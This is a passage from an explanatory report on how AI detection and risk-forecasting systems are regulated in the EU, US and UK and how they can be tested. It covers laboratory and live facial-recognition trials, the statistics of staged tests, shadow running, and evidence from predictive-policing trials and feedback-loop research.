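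Agencies can waive these practices for themselves, but they must report each waiver to OMB and disclose it publicly, along with an annual inventory of their AI uses. They had 365 days, until April 2026, to document compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. PolicyRisk, a compliance website, listed the memorandum as still in force in May 2026. Like other internal government policies, it gives the public no right to sue an agency that ignores it.

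For organizations outside the federal government, the best-known general guidance is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress passed a law in 2022 that gives critical infrastructure operators 72 hours to report a substantial cyberattack, but the deadline applies only once the federal cybersecurity agency's detailed rule is in effect. The law does not cover an AI system's ordinary mistakes.

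### The position in the UK

The UK has no general AI law like the EU's. A police force that uses facial recognition relies on its common-law powers and must comply with the Data Protection Act 2018, the Human Rights Act 1998 and the Equality Act 2010. Under data protection law, police may process biometric data to identify people only with their consent or when strictly necessary, and must carry out an impact assessment when the risk to people's rights is high.

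The leading case shows that these general laws can require quite specific evidence. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition in Cardiff, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour. It found that officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that the force's data protection assessment was inadequate. It also found that the force had not taken reasonable steps to check whether the software's error rate differed by race or sex, and that the supplier's commercial secrecy did not excuse this failure. The court did not find that the software was biased.

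That reasoning would apply to other public bodies in Great Britain, because the duty to consider equality isn't limited to facial recognition. A council that buys software to detect "aggressive" behaviour should therefore have error rates for different groups, or a good explanation of why it can't get them.

Police and councils in England and Wales must also have regard to the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice. They do not have to obey it, but a court can take into account a failure to consider it. The College of Policing publishes national guidance on live facial recognition, including watchlists and the choice of locations. Private train companies and shops must comply with data protection law but have no legal duty to follow either document.

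The Home Office consulted from December 2025 to February 2026 on a new legal framework for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies. Unless Parliament passes a new law and ministers bring it into force, police must continue to work within the existing rules and the judgment in the Bridges case.

The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 require operators of essential services in power, water and transport to manage cyber risks and report significant incidents within 72 hours. A government bill introduced in November 2025 proposed an earlier notice within 24 hours. As in the US, these rules concern the security and continuity of the service. An operator would not have to report a detector that produces hundreds of false alerts a day but leaves the service running.

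### Duties by jurisdiction

| Rule | Who has duties | Main duties | Binding or advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU:** AI Act, Article 5 | Suppliers and deployers | No crime prediction from profiling alone; no real-time biometric identification for law enforcement outside the exceptions | Binding now |
| **EU:** AI Act, high-risk rules | Suppliers and deployers | Risk management, logs, accuracy, oversight, rights assessment, incident reports | Binding, mostly from December 2027 |
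| **EU:** AI Act, Article 4 | Suppliers and deployers of any AI | Support staff's AI literacy | Binding now, with no required level |
| **EU:** Commission's classification guidelines | Suppliers, deployers and regulators | Help in deciding what is high-risk | Advice, in draft |
| **EU:** data protection law | Organisations that use personal data | Lawful basis; impact assessment for large-scale public monitoring | Binding now |
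| **EU:** NIS2 and Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Operators of important services | Protect the service; first incident report within 24 hours | Binding through national law |
| **US:** OMB M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Test, monitor and supervise high-impact AI; stop it if they can't reduce the risks | Binding on agencies, with waivers |
| **US:** NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Any organisation that chooses it | Identify, measure and manage AI risks | Advice |
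| **UK:** data protection, equality and human rights law | Public bodies; data protection law also covers companies | Justify the use, assess its impact and check for bias | Binding now |
| **UK:** Network and Information Systems Regulations | Operators of essential services | Manage cyber risks; report significant incidents within 72 hours | Binding now |
| **UK:** Surveillance Camera Code | Police and councils in England and Wales | Consider the code when using cameras | Duty to have regard to it |
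| **UK:** College of Policing guidance | Police forces | Set rules for watchlists and locations | Advice |

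## How is a detection system tested before it goes live?

The laws described so far set no minimum detection rate for gun detectors, luggage detectors or track-intrusion alarms, so the deployer usually has to decide what to test and what counts as a pass. Testing normally starts with recorded footage or sample items, moves on to staged events at the site, and ends with shadow running, in which the system processes live data but nobody acts on its output. Each stage tends to cost more than the one before, so rejecting weak products early saves money. Official programmes already test airport baggage screening, video analytics and police facial recognition, though each covers only part of this sequence.

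### Defining the event and the pass marks

A tester first needs to define the event clearly enough that two people watching the same video would agree on whether it happened. For example, "a person on the track" leaves unclear whether to count someone sitting on the platform edge with their legs over the track. The definition also needs to specify when the event starts, so that the tester can tell whether an alert came late.

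The deployer then lists the operating conditions, such as lighting at each hour, weather, crowd density and camera angle. The list should also cover anything the system should ignore, which was unclear in the Los Angeles test.

The deployer should then set the acceptance thresholds, or pass marks, and write them down before anyone sees a result. The thresholds for a track detector need to include a minimum recall for each kind of event, a maximum number of false alerts and a maximum delay. The deployer can use the control room's workload to set the limit on false alerts. If staff have time to check 40 alerts a day from 200 cameras, the system can send at most one alert per camera every five days on average.

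The tester also has to keep the model's alert threshold the same across tests. Otherwise a supplier could lower it for the recall test and raise it for the false-alert test, passing both with settings that no installation could use at the same time.

### Footage that the supplier has not seen

A fair test uses footage that developers haven't seen, because they can tune a model until it does well on footage they know. The UK government built the Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems (i-LIDS) for this purpose, and it dates from 2006, according to the Home Office's *i-LIDS user guide*. Its scenarios included abandoned baggage, parked vehicles, people at doorways and intruders in a "sterile zone", such as the strip beside a fence where nobody should be. The dataset for each scenario held about 24 hours of footage from two or three camera views, in the weather, light and crowds expected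 there, according to the Home Office's *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems*. Suppliers could obtain training and test footage, but the Home Office withheld a further set for official evaluations.

Evaluators compared a product's alerts with a list of the real events. An alert counted as correct if it came within a set time of an event. They then combined recall and precision into one score:

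F = (α + 1) × recall × precision ÷ (recall + α × precision)

A larger α gives recall more weight, which suits a system that only saves clips for later, because an unneeded clip does little harm. A control room that must respond to every alert needs a smaller α.

The score can hide differences that matter to staff. Suppose 24 hours of footage contain 60 events. One product detects 54 of them and sends 18 false alerts, while another detects 45 and sends five. With α set to 1, both score 0.82. But across 100 similar cameras, the first would send 1,800 false alerts a day and the second 500, and few control rooms could cope with either. Precision would also be much lower at a real fence, where intrusions are far rarer. The number of false alerts per camera per day is a more useful measure for a buyer.

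Products that passed could advertise i-LIDS approval for a particular role, and Security Buyer's *How useful is the Home Office's i-LIDS video analytics tests* describes how this helped suppliers win contracts abroad. Approval never gave permission to use a product at a given site. The Home Office stopped distributing the datasets in November 2014 and has withdrawn the user guide. According to the withdrawal notice on the Home Office's *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems (i-LIDS) User Guide* (2011), the testing company BRE continued to offer sterile-zone evaluations. In 2026 i-LIDS is therefore useful mainly as a model for designing a test. A buyer who sees i-LIDS approval advertised should ask when the product passed and with which software version.

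The US standards institute NIST has used both hidden and open footage in its video tests. Its 2021 evaluation used footage that the competing teams could not see (sequestered data). In its 2024 challenge, teams ran their software on their own machines and submitted the output for scoring (NIST, 2024). This is cheaper and works for research, but a supplier with a contract at stake could watch the footage and adjust its product to suit it. A deployer should insist on hidden footage, preferably from its own cameras.

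### Airport baggage screening

Aviation has the strictest of the three regimes, because the software can replace a human check of a bag. Since April 2023, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (European Commission, 2023) has allowed airports with explosive detection scanners to have automated prohibited items detection (APID) software analyse cabin baggage images instead of a screener. A screener must resolve every alarm, but nobody has to look at the image of a bag that triggers none, so there may be no second check if the software misses a knife.

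The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body, coordinates the tests, and government-appointed laboratories carry them out. ECAC's *CEP implements testing of APIDS and EVD* (2023) lists five laboratories for this software, two in Germany and one each in France, the Netherlands and the UK. *ECAC Common Evaluation Process of Security Equipment* (Peral Pecharromán, 2014) describes the procedure. The manufacturer applies, and a management group of officials and laboratories assigns the product to a laboratory. That laboratory tests it with a method common to all the laboratories, and the group reviews and endorses the report. ECAC then sends the results for successful products to its member states and adds those products to a public list. Products that fail aren't listed, so outsiders can't tell how many there are.

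The laboratories measure whether the software raises an alarm for prohibited items in bags. The public can't see what detection rate each of the three standards requires, because the rates are in a separate Commission decision. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, says the Commission treats such decisions as classified. There is a good reason for the secrecy, since a list of what scanners may miss would help smugglers, but it also means that passengers and independent researchers have to trust the officials. The Swiss research centre CASRA (2023), which surveyed suppliers of this software, also restricted some material on certification to regulators and project members.

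A product that passes is eligible for the "EU Stamp", a marking that new equipment of this kind needs before an airport can install it. National authorities must still approve the product. ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* states that its evaluation is neither an approval nor a certification, although Bielby (2026) called it a certification in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*. Countries can also add their own requirements to the EU standard. The Dutch authority did so for detection when it assessed the Smiths Detection product, according to Passenger Terminal Today.

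ECAC's (2026) list, updated on 28 July, includes only two software developers, SeeTrue and Smiths Detection, both at Standard 1. Each result is valid only for the listed configuration, which for SeeTrue is algorithm version 41.11.0 on two named scanner models with three named types of tray. When Smiths changed its configuration, the management group endorsed the change as having no effect on detection. A similar review could also decide, case by case, how much retraining counts as a significant change under the AI Act.

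Frequent updates will strain the laboratories. In February 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* postponed a deadline for new algorithms in a different type of device, chemical trace detectors, by at least a year because ECAC had not finished its tests. The US Transportation Security Administration joined the programme in June 2025, but it isn't clear whether this will add capacity.

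The test items also have to match what people currently smuggle. The EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) reports that customs officers are seizing relatively more gun parts, which are small and easy to split between bags, and that 3D-printed weapons look different in a scan. Software that passed a test using whole metal pistols might miss gun parts and 3D-printed weapons.

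### Volunteers in a live crowd

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, tested facial recognition by sending people of known identity through real police deployments, because recorded clips and packed bags don't reproduce a busy street. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reported the first results, for software used by London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police.

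At five live deployments in 2022, 401 volunteers from the Police Cadets and agencies for actors and extras joined the crowd passing the cameras. Each volunteer walked past ten times, and staff scanned the barcode on their badge each time, so the testers knew who had passed and when. The testers let volunteers chat and wear sunhats but asked them not to look down at their phones. The volunteers were not on the police watchlist in use that day. The testers saved the video and later searched it against the volunteers' photographs mixed with about 180,000 custody images.

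Because the video still exists, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) can run newer software on the same crowd. Its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a test done this way in March 2026. At a threshold of 55, which some police deployments have used, the software recognised volunteers 89% of the time. With a watchlist of 18,000 images, about one in 5,700 people who were not on it would trigger a false alert. If 50,000 people walked past, police could expect about nine false alerts.

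That false-alert rate is less certain than it looks because it is based on false alerts triggered by only three volunteers. NPL searched the larger set of 180,000 images and divided the resulting rate by ten, which is reasonable when false alerts are rare.

NPL also judged the software equitable at this threshold. Recall ranged from 86% for white men to 94% for Black men, a gap that chance could explain, and three people are too few to compare false alerts between groups. At a threshold of 50, with the 18,000-image list, there were enough false alerts to show a statistically significant difference between groups. The worst-affected group had a false alert rate above one in 1,000, the limit suggested in College of Policing guidance. The groups may well still differ at 55, at a level too low for the test to detect. The rarity of false alerts for everyone is therefore a better argument for using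 55 than equal treatment, which the test has not shown. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition* reports that Mansfield had described a similar pattern in the earlier software to MPs and said he believed police did not use such low thresholds.

A good result from NPL does not give a police force legal permission to use the software. It helps the force choose settings and train staff, and could support its case that it has checked for bias, as the Bridges judgment requires. The programme is active in 2026, but testing has not always come before use. National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested software that forces were already using to search the Police National Database. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, then learned of "historical bias" in the software. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition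 technology report* (2025) expressed disappointment that nobody had told the regulator earlier. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate, and said in its *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* that it expected the investigation to begin by the end of March 2026.

### How many staged trials a claim needs

Staging events takes staff, safety precautions and often a closed platform, so deployers want to know how few they can get away with. Suppose a detector misses a fraction p of events and the trials are independent. The chance that it detects all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

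(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With no misses in 60 dummy drops, the Los Angeles test supports at most the claim that the detector misses fewer than about 5% (3/60) of such falls. The 3 rises to about 4.7 if the detector misses one event and to 6.3 if it misses two.

| Claimed miss rate | Trials needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
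|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 60 | 95 | 126 |
| Below 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| Below 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |

The tester has to choose the number of trials in advance and count every one. If the supplier may start again after each failure, a detector that misses 5% of events has about a one-in-five chance of detecting 60 in a row within five attempts. A supplier that fixes a real fault should get another test, but the count should restart at zero and the earlier failure should stay on record.

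Pooling different kinds of trial can also mislead. Los Angeles had 60 clean walking tests as well as the 60 drops. Pooling them into 120 clean trials would give a bound of 2.5%, but that holds only for an equal mix of walkers and fallers, and the bound for falls alone is still 5%.

Independence between trials is the hardest condition to meet. Throwing the same dummy from the same spot 60 times in one night is closer to repeating one trial than to running 60. In the NPL test, 401 people making ten walks each would produce about 4,000 passes, but each person's ten passes involve the same face, clothes and afternoon, so it is safer to count people. No volunteer triggered a false alert at thresholds of 61 and above, so with 401 people the upper bound on the false alert rate is about 0.75% for the full set of 180,000 images. Under NPL's scaling, the bound falls to roughly one in 1,300 for a watchlist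 of 18,000, which is still within the College of Policing's limit.

The same arithmetic applies to false alerts over time. After five nights without a false alert on one platform, a rate of 0.6 a night is still plausible, which would mean 60 a night across 100 similar platforms.

### New sites and deliberate evasion

The 3/n rule applies only to events like those in the test, under the same conditions. Another station may have darker platforms, different pillars or a camera that faces the morning sun, and trials at the first station cannot show how much these differences matter, however many are run. NPL's volunteers were recognised 93% of the time at Piccadilly Circus on one day and 84% on Oxford Street on another, a difference too large to be due to chance. Both days were bright and sunny, so neither figure measures performance on a wet January evening.

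A deployer that moves to a new site should therefore run new trials there. Sixty trials without a miss would support a claim that the local miss rate is below 5%, even if the first site had 3,000. The deployer can argue for fewer trials if the cameras, lighting and layout are nearly the same, but the claim then depends on that similarity, which someone has to check.

The average miss rate is almost irrelevant when an adversary can learn where a detector fails. Suppose a fence detector misses only the 1% of intruders who crawl along one shaded stretch. It works well against random trespassers, but someone who knows about that stretch can get past it every time.

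Testing against deliberate evasion therefore looks for weaknesses instead of estimating a rate. The deployer gives a team independent of the supplier a time limit, a set level of inside knowledge and a goal, such as reaching the fence without an alert. The team might try different routes, clothing, objects that block the view or patterns that confuse the model. Researchers have printed images that made person detectors overlook whoever was holding them. The test is useful for showing which methods worked and how much skill and preparation they took. If the team finds no weakness, the system has resisted that team for that long, and the 3/n rule can't turn that result into a percentage.

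Tampering needs separate tests, because an attacker may target other parts of the system instead of the model. Testers can cover a camera, turn it away, put it out of focus, cut its connection or replace live video with an old recording, and then check whether staff receive a warning and how soon. They should also test what happens when someone deliberately sets off many false alerts, since staff dealing with them may miss a real one. Deployers need to limit who sees the findings, but the person who approves the system must see them.

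### Shadow running

Staged events can show whether a system detects what it should, but they show little about how it performs during weeks of ordinary activity. Shadow running tests this by having the system process the live feed and send its alerts to an evaluation team instead of the control room. Reviewers, ideally two working independently, label each alert as correct, a technical false alert or operationally irrelevant. From the shadow run, the deployer learns the system's precision, the number of alerts per shift, and how often the software stopped or lagged.

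Measuring recall is harder, because nobody has a complete list of what happened. The evaluation team can compare the alerts with staff incident reports, but those miss events too. It can watch randomly chosen hours of video, which works for common events such as badly parked cars but rarely catches events that happen only twice a year, such as intrusions. Reviewing moments when the model's score was just below the alert threshold is more efficient, but won't reveal events that the model scored near zero. For rare events, the best option is to stage some during the shadow period without telling the reviewers when.

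The test period should be long enough to include the conditions the deployer listed at the start. A four-week test in June would miss dark evenings, winter coats and Christmas crowds. If the deployer can't wait for winter, it can approve the system for summer use and keep testing.

The deployer also needs a rule for real emergencies. A reviewer who sees a person on the track should report it through the normal channels and note the time, even if this interferes with the test. Reviewers may look at alerts hours late, so nobody should count on them for protection. Data protection law applies throughout, because the system processes footage of real people whether or not anyone acts on its alerts.

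Shadow running can't test how people respond to alerts, because nobody acts on them. It would not have exposed the missed cancellation at Kenwood High School, but a drill could have. Before the system goes live, the deployer should send clearly marked test alerts to everyone on the real distribution list, cancel some of them, and find out who noticed the cancellations.

### From test results to a decision

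By this stage the deployer may have a laboratory pass, some staged trials, an evasion report and weeks of shadow data, and someone has to judge whether they add up to an acceptable system. The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for building that argument for a machine-learning component. It has six stages, which for a track-intrusion detector would run roughly as follows:

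1. Define the component's role in the wider system and the hazard it must help to control, in this case a train hitting someone.
2. Turn that into requirements for the model, such as detecting 99% of people within two seconds in the listed conditions.
3. Show that the training and test data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for those requirements.
4. Record how the developers trained the model and why they chose that design.
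5. Verify the model on data that played no part in its development.
6. Show that it still meets the requirements once installed, with real cameras, networks and changing conditions.

Each stage produces evidence and a written argument, so a reviewer can trace a safety claim back to particular tests. In the example, the 99% in stage 2 means the tester should plan for at least 300 trials without a failure, and the listed conditions determine where and when to stage them. The safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake described earlier used AMLAS. It took a lot of work even though its claim was narrow, covering a brake that ran only in a simulator under deliberately simple conditions.

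AMLAS does not set performance thresholds, so someone still has to decide whether 99% is enough. That depends on how many people fall, how quickly trains can stop and what other protection exists. Whether the data is "complete" is also a matter of judgement, because nobody can list everything that might appear in front of a camera. AMLAS concentrates on the machine-learning component, so the deployer needs separate evidence about control-room staff and attackers. An assessor could follow all six stages and still disagree with the conclusion, but the written argument would show which step they disagreed with.

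An operator can approve only some of a system's functions or limit how they are used. A railway might approve alerts for people on the track but leave bag detection switched off, or allow the system to warn staff but not to stop trains. The decision should name the person who approved the system and record the software version, cameras, alert threshold and conditions that the tests covered. If any of those changes, that person should decide which tests to repeat before staff rely on the alerts again.

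## Can a forecast of risk be validated?

A tester can throw a dummy onto a railway track to see whether a detector sends an alert, but no single event can test a forecast of risk. If software gives a street a 20% risk of burglary next week, the forecast could be sound whether or not a burglary happens, so a tester can judge the software only over many such forecasts. Most public trials concern police forecasts of crime, but a railway that forecasts trespass or track defects faces the same problems.

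### Calibration and hit rate

A forecast is calibrated if incidents happen at the predicted rate. About a fifth of the streets given a 20% risk of burglary should have one. Calibration alone isn't much use, because a forecast that gave every street the city's average risk would be well calibrated but wouldn't help the police decide where to go.

The hit rate is the share of incidents that happen in the flagged places, much like recall for a detector. Anyone can raise it by flagging more of the map, so a fair comparison requires dividing it by the share of the area flagged. If 5% of a city's burglaries happen in the 1% of its area that a forecast flags, the forecast does five times better than flagging places at random. A forecast's precision is the share of flagged places where an incident followed. The developers of the best-known crime software published hit rates and its critics published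 precision, so the two sides seem to disagree more than they do.

Both figures take a long time to measure when incidents are rare. If software rated one New York subway station at twice the average risk of track trespass, the MTA would need more than three and a half years of records to see about 20 incidents there, compared with the ten expected at an average station. Pooling records from many stations is quicker, but it tests how accurate the forecasts are on average, not whether the forecast for that station is right.

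The records also depend on where people looked. Inspectors who walk one stretch of track every week and another every month will find more defects on the first, even if the rails are equally worn. A forecast trained on their reports may score well against next year's reports because the same inspectors compiled both.

### When prevention makes a good forecast look bad

Suppose software correctly rates 200 streets at a 20% risk of burglary next week. If nobody acts, about 40 of them will have a burglary. But police patrol all 200 and prevent half of the burglaries, so only about 20 streets have one, and the software seems to have overstated the risk twofold. Suppose a worse product also rates 200 streets at 20%, but their true risk is 10% and patrols prevent nothing. About 20 streets will again have a burglary. The records would look the same in both cases, although only the first product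 rated the risk correctly.

Police can tell the two apart by choosing 100 of the streets at random for extra patrols and leaving the rest with their usual patrols.

| | Burglaries on 100 patrolled streets | Burglaries on 100 other streets |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate forecast, patrols prevent half | 10 | 20 |
| Forecast twice too high, patrols do nothing | 10 | 10 |

The police can use the right-hand column to test the forecast and the gap between the columns to test the patrols. They would have to repeat the comparison for several weeks, because chance could shrink a true gap of ten to almost nothing, or double it, in a single week.

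### The Los Angeles trial

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested forecasting software in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day the software and a crime analyst separately marked 150-by-150-metre boxes on a map where they expected burglary, car theft or theft from vehicles, usually 20 boxes for each 12-hour shift. A random draw then decided which map the officers received. The two maps looked alike, and the officers didn't know there were two kinds.

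The software borrowed its method from the study of earthquake aftershocks. It calculated the risk in each box at time t as

risk = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the box's long-term crime rate, estimated from the past 365 days. Each earlier crime, at time tᵢ, adds risk that fades at a speed set by ω, and θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime triggers.

On days when officers used the analyst's map, the software's map served as a held-back forecast, and vice versa. In Southwest Division, 4.7% of crimes fell in the software's unused boxes and 2.1% in the analyst's, with about 1.3% of the area flagged. In two divisions in Kent, England, where police held back every forecast, the figures were 9.8% and 6.8% for the software and 6.8% and 4.0% for the analyst. The software's results look much weaker when measured by precision. Its 46 hits in Southwest came from about 4,680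 boxes, so roughly 99% of the boxes had no recorded crime of the type forecast.

The software's hit rate fell to 3.9% when officers patrolled its boxes in Southwest. Mohler and colleagues had expected a fall, since patrols should prevent some of the predicted crimes. But with only 84 hits across the two conditions, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The trial is best known for a 7.4% reduction in crime, which Mohler and colleagues estimated from patrol time rather than by comparing the two kinds of day. On days with the software's map, each extra 1,000 minutes that officers spent in the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime. The trial randomised which map officers received, but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers visited the boxes when they had time, and they have less time on busy days, so some of the association may arise because crime reduces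 patrol time, not because patrols reduce crime.

The estimated effect for the analysts' maps was about half as large and not statistically significant, but the difference between the two effects isn't significant either. A direct comparison in Foothill Division shows almost no difference, with police recording 346 of the target crimes on 62 days with the software's map and 347 on 62 days with the analyst's. A trial of this size could well have missed a difference of a few per cent, so it can't settle whether the software prevented more crime than the analysts did, though there is much stronger evidence that it located crime better.

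It is less clear that the software needed to be so elaborate. A simple map of the past seven days' crimes would have predicted 2.9% of crimes in Southwest, slightly more than the analyst did. The software had a year of data, and after 30 days 62% of its boxes were still in the same places, so much of its advantage may have come from identifying long-term trouble spots. A map that counted a year's crimes would identify these too, but the published hit rates for simple maps are only for those using three or seven days of crimes. Two of the seven authors had founded PredPol, a company that sold such forecasts, and three more sat on its advisory board, which is another reason to want an independent comparison.

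### Shreveport, Philadelphia and Plainfield

Police in Shreveport, Louisiana, ran a more direct comparison in 2012, which Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood evaluated for RAND in 2014. A random draw assigned one district in each of three matched pairs to use forecasts. Those districts received maps of blocks where a statistical model predicted at least a 40% chance of a property crime in the next month. The other three received ordinary maps of recent crimes. Both groups had overtime money for extra patrols.

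RAND found no statistically significant difference in crime. The experiment could have detected only a large effect, because it covered six districts and their crime counts varied widely from month to month. The districts also used the forecasts differently. Commanders never held the monthly meetings at which they were supposed to agree on tactics, and monthly patrol effort fell by more than 60% over the trial. In the first four months, two districts under one command had 35% less property crime than their comparison districts, but the advantage disappeared as their effort declined. Those two districts put in 4,062 officer hours, against 1,172 in the third district that used the forecasts. The early result can't be credited to the forecasts, because it may reflect the patrols, the commander or chance.

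In a later randomised trial in Philadelphia, Ratcliffe (2020) reported reductions in property crime where marked cars patrolled the forecast areas. The areas were so small that few crimes happened in each, which again limited what the trial could detect. Larger areas would contain more crimes, but officers would know less precisely where to go.

Police officers in Plainfield, New Jersey, showed little interest in the forecasts their city bought from PredPol (later renamed Geolitica), which created something close to a held-back test. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 of the forecasts, from February to December 2018, with crime reports. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type in the predicted place and shift. Precision was below 0.5% overall and 0.1% for burglary.

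Neither prevention nor unreported crime explains these misses. The Markup had removed the 129 forecasts for locations that police cars visited, and city officials said that officers never used the software to direct patrols. Less than half of violent and property crimes in the US were reported to police in 2022, but even tripling the hits would have raised the precision to little more than 1%.

Still, the software produced about 80 forecasts a day in a city that never recorded more than 22 crimes of any type in one day during that period, so even perfect foresight would have left most of the boxes empty. The Markup's article doesn't report how a simple hotspot map would have done with the same number of boxes, so it's hard to say whether the software was poor or the task was close to impossible in a city of 54,000 people. Either way, officers would have had to visit more than 230 boxes for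 each crime correctly forecast. Visits can do harm as well as waste time, as the criminologist David Weisburd told The Markup, because "bad things could happen" wherever police go.

### Chicago's list of people at risk

In 2013 Chicago's police used arrest networks to list the 426 people with the highest estimated risk of being involved in gun violence. Local commanders decided what to do about them. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared the people on the list with similar people who weren't. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting, possibly because officers looked for suspects on the list.

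A police force that judged the list by arrests would have counted those cases as successful forecasts. Acting on the forecast may have made it look more accurate than it was, the opposite of what happens when patrols prevent a burglary. The remedy is to measure an outcome that the police don't produce themselves, such as gunshot injuries treated in hospital.

Low base rates also limit what a better model can achieve. Saunders and colleagues describe an imaginary method that selects a group in which six of every 100,000 people will kill, instead of one. The supplier could advertise a 500% improvement, but the police would have to work with all 100,000 people to prevent at most six homicides.

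Chicago kept expanding the programme without checking whether it worked. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that 399,412 people had risk scores by July 2018. Anyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offence, received a score, while a shooting victim who had never been arrested did not. The police left the scores unchanged from August 2016 until January 2019. When RAND published its evaluation of version 1, the department said it was already using version 5, and nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5. Staff also misunderstood the scores. One intelligence officer believed that everyone with a score was a gang member, but only about 16% were. The police ended the programme in November 2019. In the EU, such scoring is now illegal if it relies solely on profiling.

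### Feedback between patrols and records

Software that learns from police records may be learning from the results of its own forecasts. Officers go to the flagged district, find offences there and record them, and the software then flags the district again. Kristian Lum and William Isaac demonstrated this in 2016 by simulating the use of PredPol's method to look for drug crime in Oakland, California. The simulated patrols kept returning to the same neighbourhoods, even though health survey data suggested that drug use was spread much more widely.

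Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the effect with two districts. An officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B. Each day the officer visits one district, chosen at random in proportion to the crimes recorded there so far, and adds any crime found to the record. B should receive about 52% of the visits. Ensign and colleagues prove that it eventually receives all of them. If B has a share x of past records, its expected share of the next recorded crime is

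0.11x ÷ (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

which is always larger than x. Each round therefore tilts the records a little further towards B.

The proof doesn't show how quickly this happens, and for two such similar districts it is extremely slow. The ratio of B's records to A's grows only as the tenth root of the growth in A's records. If the two districts started with equal records, B would have nine times as many as A only after A's had grown about 3.5-billion-fold. Software that forgets old crimes reaches this point sooner, but with a memory of about a year it would still need roughly two decades.

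Initially skewed records are a more immediate problem. If the two districts have the same crime rate but A starts with 60 records and B with 40, the officer will probably keep making about 60% of visits to A, and the software will never detect that the rates are equal. The Oakland data were far more skewed. One area had 87 times as many recorded drug incidents as another (609 versus seven), although its estimated drug use was only 1.6 times as high.

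The developers' best reply is that their software mostly used crimes that victims report, such as burglary and car theft, which are recorded no matter where police patrol. Ensign and colleagues' formula suggests that this helps a great deal when districts are similar. If reported crimes carry half the weight, B's long-run share is 53.6% instead of the correct 52.4%. The error is larger when districts differ more, which is also when forecasts are most useful. With crime rates of 10% and 30%, the quieter district should receive 25% of visits but gets only 18%. The reply also assumes that victims everywhere report crime at the same rate, which they don't, and it doesn't apply to forecasts of drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves.

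A second reply draws on arrests in the Los Angeles trial. Researchers who included PredPol's founders found more arrests at the locations the software chose, but no more than the higher crime rate there would explain. This is some evidence that officers didn't arrest people more readily at those locations, but it doesn't show whether the crime records were already skewed. In 2021, The Markup found that PredPol's forecasts in 38 cities fell disproportionately on low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. That doesn't prove the forecasts were wrong, but it means that people in those neighbourhoods bore more of the harm when they were.

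Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that doesn't require access to the software's code. If 90% of patrols go to district A and 10% to district B, the police discard 90% of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. The remaining records reflect how much crime officers find per visit. In simulations with the Oakland data, this moved the forecasts close to the correct split. The correction works only if the police label each crime as reported or discovered, and it may fail if reporting rates vary between districts. Mohler and colleagues suggest adding patrol times and locations to the model, which would also require accurate patrol logs. Of the 38 police departments The Markup asked for logs, only Plainfield supplied more than a day's worth.

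### What has replaced these systems

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a company known for gunshot detection, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to a patrol management product called Resource Router. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's crime prediction code, but it had acquired another forecasting company, HunchLab, in 2018. Some customers had lost interest in forecasts before the closure. San Ramon, California, chose Geolitica's cheapest package, which showed police where officers had patrolled but gave no automated predictions. A patrol map is much easier to validate than a forecast because a deployer can check it against vehicle locations.

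Other cities kept the analysis of places but changed the response. In Newark, New Jersey, researchers used risk terrain modelling, which compares crime locations with land use, and found that many serious assaults happened on vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces. If these changes work, they also stop the forecast from coming true, but a new building stays in place, so researchers have years to compare its street with similar ones.

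In August 2025 the UK government announced a larger programme, an interactive map of England and Wales intended to use data from police, councils and social services to show where crime, especially knife crime, is likely to happen. The government offered an initial £4 million, asked for prototypes by April 2026 and aims to have the full map working by 2030. It could test a prototype cheaply by giving it data only up to a certain date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Knife crime rises and falls for many reasons, so a national fall after the launch would be poor evidence that the map works. Data from social services also raises the inspection problem in a new form, because it describes the families officials already know.

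### Simulated crowds and events that have never happened

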